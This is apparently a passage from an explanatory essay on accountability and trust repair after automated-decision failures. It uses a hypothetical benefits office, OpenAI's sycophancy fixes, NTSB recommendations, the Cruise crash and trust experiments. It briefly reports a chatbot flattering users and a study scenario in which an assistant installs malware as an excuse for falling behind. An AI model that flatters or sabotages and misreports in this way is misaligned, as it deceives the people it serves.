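OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and explain known limitations even for small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and the other metrics looked good. The new tests will run even if nobody remembers the flattery episode, but the commitment to block a launch depends on managers being willing to delay something that users like.

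Later models flattered people less, at least by OpenAI's own measurements. The score for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests published in August 2025. In early real-world use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. An update that October reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

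These are large improvements, but OpenAI evaluated its own model, and it measured the model's answers rather than their effects on users. GPT-5 was also a new model, so we can't tell from the figures how much the new launch rules contributed. After some users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests found no increase in sycophancy, in a post quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI was right to measure again, because a later improvement to something else can easily undo a repair.

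The benefits office could borrow the rule about testers' impressions. If two reviewers said the flags from a new version seemed odd, the system manager would have a week to turn that impression into something countable, such as the share of flags on housing costs, and could not install the version until then.

### Recommendations that nobody carries out

Deciding on a change does not guarantee that anyone will make it. Buchanan and Macaulay, of Cranfield University, describe a patient who went into hospital for minor surgery in 2005 and died later that year from an interaction between two drugs. Buchanan's *Why do we insist on blaming people when things go wrong?* gives a fuller account with invented names and lists many things that went wrong. The patient fell because of a faulty walking frame and had a hip operation, after which she was prescribed the two drugs. Doctors were confused about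 who was responsible for her, staff missed her decline over a holiday weekend, and one of the two medicines that could have countered the interaction was out of stock.

An inquiry made 46 recommendations, and three later reviews checked progress. By the last review, in 2010, the hospital had completed only 19 of the recommendations.

Buchanan and Macaulay think the problem is how organisations handle change, not the failure to learn that is usually blamed, since the lessons were all in the report. Inquiries take so long that the urgency fades. Outsiders write the recommendations, and departments that had nothing to do with the incident see no reason to change. Often the list of recommendations is dauntingly long, and either nobody is clearly responsible for carrying them out or the person responsible lacks the authority to do it.

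One hospital can't show how common this is, but *The six Rs of why organisations fail to learn from a crisis* (Pilbeam, 2018), drawing on ten case studies from the public and private sectors, also finds that similar incidents commonly recur after an investigation. The point about long lists is a warning to anyone using CAST. It is also in tension with Buchanan and Macaulay's own advice to combine safety changes with other improvements that people have always wanted, which might win support but makes the list longer.

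### The Washington recommendations, nearly two years on

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026, a year after the collision, and 33 of them were for the FAA. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* notes that the recommendations are not binding. The NTSB can therefore publish its opinion of the FAA's progress but can't order it to act.

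In May the FAA told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the NTSB's safety recommendations and expected to address more than half by the end of 2027. It said only that it was reviewing or evaluating many of the others. In July the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). By September the NTSB had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, a rating it gives when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem or takes too long, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*.

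Counting recommendations is a crude way to judge this, because some matter far more than others. FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* records that the agency restricted helicopters near the airport within days of the collision. The agency has since stopped controllers in most controlled airspace from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight. Those changes probably did more to prevent another collision there than a dozen training courses would.

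The best-known unfinished item is ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft are broadcasting. Since 2008, the NTSB has argued for making it compulsory. Homendy told Shepardson that it could have alerted the airline pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. Opponents in Congress worried about the cost to owners of small aircraft. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, though American Airlines has spent about $50,000 per airliner to install the equipment.

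On 7 December 2026, leaders of the congressional committees agreed on a bill that would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*). The deadline would fall 23 years after the NTSB first pressed for the requirement. Congress had not yet voted, but the Associated Press expected the measure to go into a larger package, probably a spending bill due for a vote that week.

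A recommendation may be carried out without fixing the problem. A National Academies report in November found that the FAA had not consistently evaluated whether its corrective actions were effective (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*). The agreed bill helps a little, because it narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position and orders a report comparing how often agencies use the exemption before and after the change (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The NTSB also wants the FAA to define what counts as a close encounter between aircraft and publish a database of these encounters, which would let outsiders see whether the skies around an airport were getting safer.

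### An owner, a deadline, a measure and a way back in

For each change, the benefits office should name one person who has the authority to make it, set a date, and choose a measure that would show whether fewer people are being harmed. It should also say what would reopen the case. After Ana's appeal, the list might have three entries:

| Change | Owner | Deadline | Measure of effect | What reopens the case |
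|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average four-weekly wages | Vendor's release manager | 30 June | No wrongful refusals over second paydays in three months | One such refusal, or a new version of the model |
| Block refusals without a payslip | Office's system manager | 31 July | The software blocks every seeded refusal without one; decisions take at most two days longer | Reviewers attach other documents to get past the block |
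| Send appeal rulings to whoever writes the manual | Clerk of the appeal body | 1 June | A reply within seven days | Two rulings without a reply |

The measure has to be something that happens often enough to count. Suppose the office waits three months after the model goes back into use for people paid every four weeks, and the vendor's repair has in fact done nothing:

| What the office counts | Expected number in three months | Chance of seeing none anyway |
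|---|---|---|
| Evictions after any wrongful refusal | 1 | 37% |
| Lost appeals over second paydays | 1.5 | 22% |
| Wrongful refusals over second paydays, found by checking payslips in every such case | 15 | About 1 in 3 million |

Evictions matter most, but three months without one is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Checking the payslips of everyone refused after a second payday takes some effort, but it shows clearly whether the repair worked. The office should also watch for side effects, such as longer waits or more improper claims being approved.

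The power to reopen the case should belong to somewho gains nothing from keeping it closed, such as the clerk of the appeal body. A manager who has told the minister that the problem is solved will find reasons to treat the next complaint as a one-off. If the vendor misses its deadline, the flags for people paid every four weeks should stay off, so that the delay hurts the vendor and the office more than the claimants.

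## Regaining trust after a failure

Even if the vendor delivers the corrected model on time and it does average four-weekly wages, the office still has to decide when to switch the flags back on for people like Ana. Claimants who heard about her eight weeks without money may now distrust parts of the office that had nothing to do with it. Or a well-written apology may regain their trust before anyone has checked that the repair worked.

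### How distrust spreads

One unreliable device can reduce people's trust in the reliable ones. In 2010 Keller and Rice had volunteers fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid that warned of faults. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, reports that when one aid was unreliable, people also trusted the reliable one less. In a follow-up with four gauges, people were told accurately how reliable each aid was, but an unreliable aid still lowered their trust in the others.

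In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then tried eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were perfect, but people behaved as if they trusted the perfect ones less too. False alarms from the bad aid did more damage than misses. They made people slower to act on the other aids' warnings and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its aid gave no warning.

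The volunteers in these experiments all came from one university, and none was flying a real aircraft. But the result about false alarms is a concern for the benefits office, because seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. A reviewer who has repeatedly seen the model fail on irregular wages may stop paying attention to its flags on housing costs, where it does well.

Passengers react similarly. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people in Europe to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also gave lower trust ratings to the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the video screen. Winter and colleagues consider this somewhat illogical because the devices are independent. But the same airline maintains all of them, so a passenger has some reason to doubt the flaps after the masks malfunction.

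### From one government's AI to another's

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether distrust also spreads between public bodies. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had mistakenly cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A sample matched to the American population and a sample of technology workers showed similar gaps.

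Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see all algorithms as much the same. In Study 3, they told some participants that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected error for an algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.45 for a person. In another study, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised from the failure as much as everyone else.

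None of the main experiments included a group that read about no failure, so they cannot show exactly how much each failure changed people's minds. Some of the gap might reflect a dislike of algorithms that people already had. Study 3 is fairly good evidence against this, because a general dislike should have persisted after people were told that algorithms differ.

Study 6 used three experiments on different public services to test what people would do after a failure. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, people scored 3.15 for disability benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after reading about a person's. Among parents considering a family benefit, the scores were 3.97 and 2.93. These are the stated intentions of online volunteers, and many people who need the money would apply anyway. But if some people do stay away, the office won't learn about them from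 its appeals or complaints.

Research since 2024 mostly supports the finding, but explanations for it differ. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people again generalised more from AI errors than from human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. If that is right, an office might do better to show that its own system has changed than to explain that other systems are different.

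*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found more mixed results for moral judgements. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, they thought worse of other assistants too, about equally for chatbots and humans. In the second, where the assistant had a name and participants rated AIs or humans in general, their bad opinion spread to AIs but not to humans. The double standard may therefore depend on how broad a group people have in mind.

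When a human working with an AI system fails, the loss of trust may also be limited to that human. In an experiment on technicians, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) found that an expert's failure reduced trust in the expert but had no clear effect on trust in the AI or the team. The paper did not directly test whether trust fell more in the expert than in the AI.

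Some of this spreading distrust is reasonable. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes researchers' argument that systems built on the same data or underlying model may fail the same people repeatedly. If a neighbouring office uses the same vendor as Ana's, a fault in one office's system is a good reason to check the other's. An office that wants to reassure people by stressing how different its system is should therefore also publish what the two systems share, including the vendor, the training data and the underlying model.

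### Reassurance from a description

In Study 5, the most worrying of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people read that the state of Michigan had got most of its disability benefit calculations wrong and then judged a plan for Ohio.

| Who failed in Michigan | Who would decide in Ohio | Expected likelihood of error, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | An algorithm | 5.39 |
| A person | A person | 4.60 |
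| An algorithm | A person, after an algorithm's initial calculation | 4.30 |

Adding a person to the description removed the extra distrust. The difference between 4.60 and 4.30 could be chance. But participants learned only that the algorithm would assist a person who made the final decision. They did not know how much time that person had, what was in the file or how often he or she caught a mistake.

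Longoni and colleagues suggest emphasising human oversight to stop distrust from spreading. That is decent advice for the careful benefits office, where reviewers clear 80% of false flags. But the rubber-stamping office could emphasise human oversight in its leaflets too, reassure just as many claimants and still wrongly refuse 3,150 of them a year. The experiment gives some support to Green's warning that human oversight can create a false sense of security.

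An office that tells the public its staff review every claim the system flags should also publish, in the same place, the share of the system's errors those staff caught when tested, and the date of the test. "A trained member of staff decides every flagged claim" is much less reassuring if readers also learn that staff missed nine in ten of the claims flagged by mistake.

### The Gillespie and Dietz model

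The management researchers Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), set out what an organisation has to do to regain trust. They wrote about employees who no longer trust their employer, but most of the model applies to claimants too. People judge an organisation by its ability, its benevolence (whether it cares about those it affects) and its integrity. After a failure, the organisation has to put limits in place that prevent a repeat, which Gillespie and Dietz call distrust regulation. It also has to give people positive reasons to trust it, which they call trustworthiness demonstration. They propose four stages:

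1. **Immediate response.** The organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops any cause that it already knows about.
2. **Diagnosis.** It finds out what went wrong across the whole organisation and publishes the findings. A rushed diagnosis is likely to be wrong, while a slow one looks incompetent.
3. **Reform.** It apologises for what the diagnosis found, offers to make amends and changes the faulty parts.
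4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the changes worked and acts on the answer.

Regret comes before apology because on the first day the office can be sorry that Ana went without money, but it does not yet know what it did wrong. An apology for the wrong thing would need correcting later. According to a version of the model for managers in Reuters Events, the first stage can take 24 to 72 hours, and a deceitful denial adds a second failure of integrity to the original one.

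Gillespie and Dietz also predict that positive demonstrations will help more after a failure of ability, and that limits on future conduct will help more after a failure of integrity or benevolence. One good performance is decent evidence of ability because an incompetent organisation could hardly have managed it, but one honest statement is weak evidence of integrity because dishonest people also tell the truth when it suits them. Ana's office made an error with a calendar, so a model that handles the calendar correctly might convince people. At the Post Office, people knew about faults in Horizon and maintained that the data were accurate, so better accounting software would not have been enough.

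All parts of the organisation also have to send the same message. If the office apologises to Ana while its lawyers fight an identical appeal from somebody else, people will probably believe the lawyers. *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) compares six ways of restoring trust and concludes that none is reliable by itself.

Gillespie and Dietz drew the model's proposals from earlier research and cases, but they did not test the model as a whole. They warn that applying it can be expensive and that a completely frank diagnosis may reduce trust at first.

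### Apologies, explanations, money and outside checks

Much of the experimental evidence on repairing trust comes from studies in which robots make mistakes in front of volunteers. A combined analysis of 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, found that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. They also become less effective after repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired trust after three mistakes.

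Promises are especially risky. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response to its failure. The office should therefore avoid telling Ana that this will never happen again. It could instead promise to check the payslips of everyone refused after a second payday, which is within its control.

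Explanations help more when they are specific, but the most persuasive explanation may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming something external repaired trust best and blaming a lack of integrity repaired it least. Gillespie and Dietz, however, expect an organisation's apology to work better if it accepts responsibility, partly because insiders know what really happened. Both could be right, since a volunteer in a robot experiment has no insiders to ask. Ana has none either, and she might well accept a letter blaming her employer's payroll system, so the appeal body should check the office's explanation before it goes out.

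Gillespie and Dietz cite an experiment by Bottom and colleagues in which offers to make amends restored cooperation better than words alone. This is a reason to send the money with the apology, but the main reason to pay is that the office owes Ana her €300, even if she never trusts it again.

Outside checks seem to do most to rebuild trust when the organisation volunteers for them. Gillespie and Dietz cite research by Nakayachi and Watabe in which consumers thought better of an organisation that had voluntarily accepted monitoring and penalties. If a regulator imposes the same checks, people may suspect that the organisation is complying only to avoid punishment and will look for a way round them. But an organisation that volunteers usually also chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor can see, so voluntary checks could reassure people more than imposed ones while protecting them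 less. The office can reduce this risk by volunteering for a check it does not control, such as an audit by someone the appeal body picks.

Even after a good repair, people take time to change their minds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. So if a run of correct flags should raise a reviewer's estimate from 50% to 70%, she might raise it only to 60%. People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. An estimate ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate three or four points higher on the next, even though the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks.

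Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, found something similar in a workplace field experiment. When a logistics algorithm broke down for a while, staff relied on it less, and their reliance did not fully recover once it was working again. But the breakdown also led some of those who had relied on it most to put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. Returning to the old level of reliance would be a strange goal for the benefits office, since that much reliance had let Ana's refusal through.

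### Healthy distrust

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people sometimes ought to distrust an AI system even if it passes every test. In one imagined case, a health insurer uses a certified system to predict illness and raises some customers' premiums as a result. The insurer makes more money if the system overestimates the risk of illness, so a customer has good reason to be wary even if its predictions have been accurate so far.

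Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from Luhmann between risk, which people take through their own decisions, and danger, which comes from outside. The managers of the benefits office took a risk when they bought the model, but for Ana the model is a danger. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that asking people in her position for trust makes little sense. People in her position can still be critical of the institution and ask whether it should use the system at all.

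Distrust also has drawbacks. Paaßen and colleagues cite research in which distrustful people did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but also research in which distrust made people reject accurate information. A claimant who believes nothing the office tells her may not apply for money she is entitled to. And if reviewers distrust every flag equally, they won't use the model the office paid for.

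The aim should be trust that matches how well the system performs, so a person may trust an office on some tasks and not others. Ana could reasonably trust it on housing costs but insist that a person read her payslips. A successful trust campaign may even leave claimants worse informed. If their trust rises by 20 points in a survey while reviewers still clear only 10% of false flags, the office has improved its public relations without correcting a larger share of its errors.

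Matching trust to performance is harder when the incentives are bad, because performance can change after the test. The insurer's customer cannot know whether next year's version will be as accurate. Someone in that position needs to know who profits from errors as well as how often they happen.

### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

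The engineering firm Exponent later found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. An attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and looked before driving on. The fault was serious but repairable, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

The damage from Cruise's statements about the crash was harder to repair. The day after the crash, its staff met officials from several agencies, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its permits, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video, while the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had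 misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed nine other senior people in December.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had planned to show officials the video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection apparently kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials.

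In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A company may admit things in a settlement partly to end the case, so the admission does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong about what individual employees intended. But it is a good reason to be cautious when a company pays for a review of its own honesty, even one as critical as Quinn Emanuel's.

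Cruise did much of what Gillespie and Dietz recommend. It changed the software, published the diagnosis, replaced its leaders and went back to testing with human drivers on board. But it had failed at the first stage, when one sentence disclosing the dragging could have kept a failure of ability from also becoming a failure of integrity. Even with that disclosure, the DMV might have suspended the permits because the car had dragged someone along the street.

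In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, and Cruise never restarted its driverless service. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so lost trust was probably only part of the reason. Waymo, Cruise's main rival in San Francisco, kept its permits and expanded, so regulators, at least, did not treat one company's failure as proof that all driverless cars were unsafe.

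### A test for restarting

The DMV set no fixed length for Cruise's suspension, which made sense because reaching an end date would not show that the problems had been fixed. The benefits office should likewise bring back its flags only if test results support doing so. It could have the corrected model and its reviewers assess claims from people paid every four weeks, but pay everyone during the trial. An auditor would then check the decisions against payslips and count how many people the office would have wrongly refused.

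If the auditor checks 300 cases and finds no errors, then at 95% confidence the audit rules out only error rates above about 1%. A system with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of deciding all 300 cases correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the vendor can't yet claim that the problem is solved. When an audit finds no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

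If 2% of the office's claimants are paid every four weeks, that is 2,000 people a year, and the old system wrongly refused about 60 of them.

| Cases checked, with no errors | Error rates ruled out | Wrongful refusals a year that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 60 |
| 300 | Above 1% | 20 |
| 600 | Above 0.5% | 10 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 2 |

A hundred clean cases would barely distinguish the new model from the old one. Three thousand would be very reassuring, but this group takes a year and a half to file that many claims. The office could add old claims to the trial, as long as the vendor did not use them to correct the model.

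The auditor also has to draw the cases from the right group. In the careful office, the old system wrongly refused 700 of the 100,000 claimants, or 0.7%. In a random sample of 300 claims from the whole office, that unrepaired system would have had a 12% chance of passing with no errors. Readers should therefore check who was in the sample before looking at the score.

A good system will often fail an audit that requires a perfect score. If the true error rate is 0.2%, or four people a year, a 300-case audit will still find at least one error 45% of the time. The office would then be tempted to repeat the audit until it passed, but a system with a 1% error rate would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Checking 475 cases and allowing one error would be better, because it gives the same assurance about the 1% limit and lets the good system pass about three times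 in four. After a failed audit, the office should have to find and repair a cause before it tries again.

A council or another body that answers to the public should decide whether 1% is low enough. It should do so before the audit starts, after hearing from claimants who have lost payments. Neither the vendor nor the managers should set the threshold, because the vendor wants the model back in use and the managers want their targets back. The appeal body should appoint the auditor, who should publish every result, including the failures, without waiting for the office's approval.

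The notice to claimants could be short: "We checked 300 cases and found no wrongful refusals. Up to 20 people a year could still be wrongly refused." Ana could believe this and still send in her payslips before anyone asks for them.
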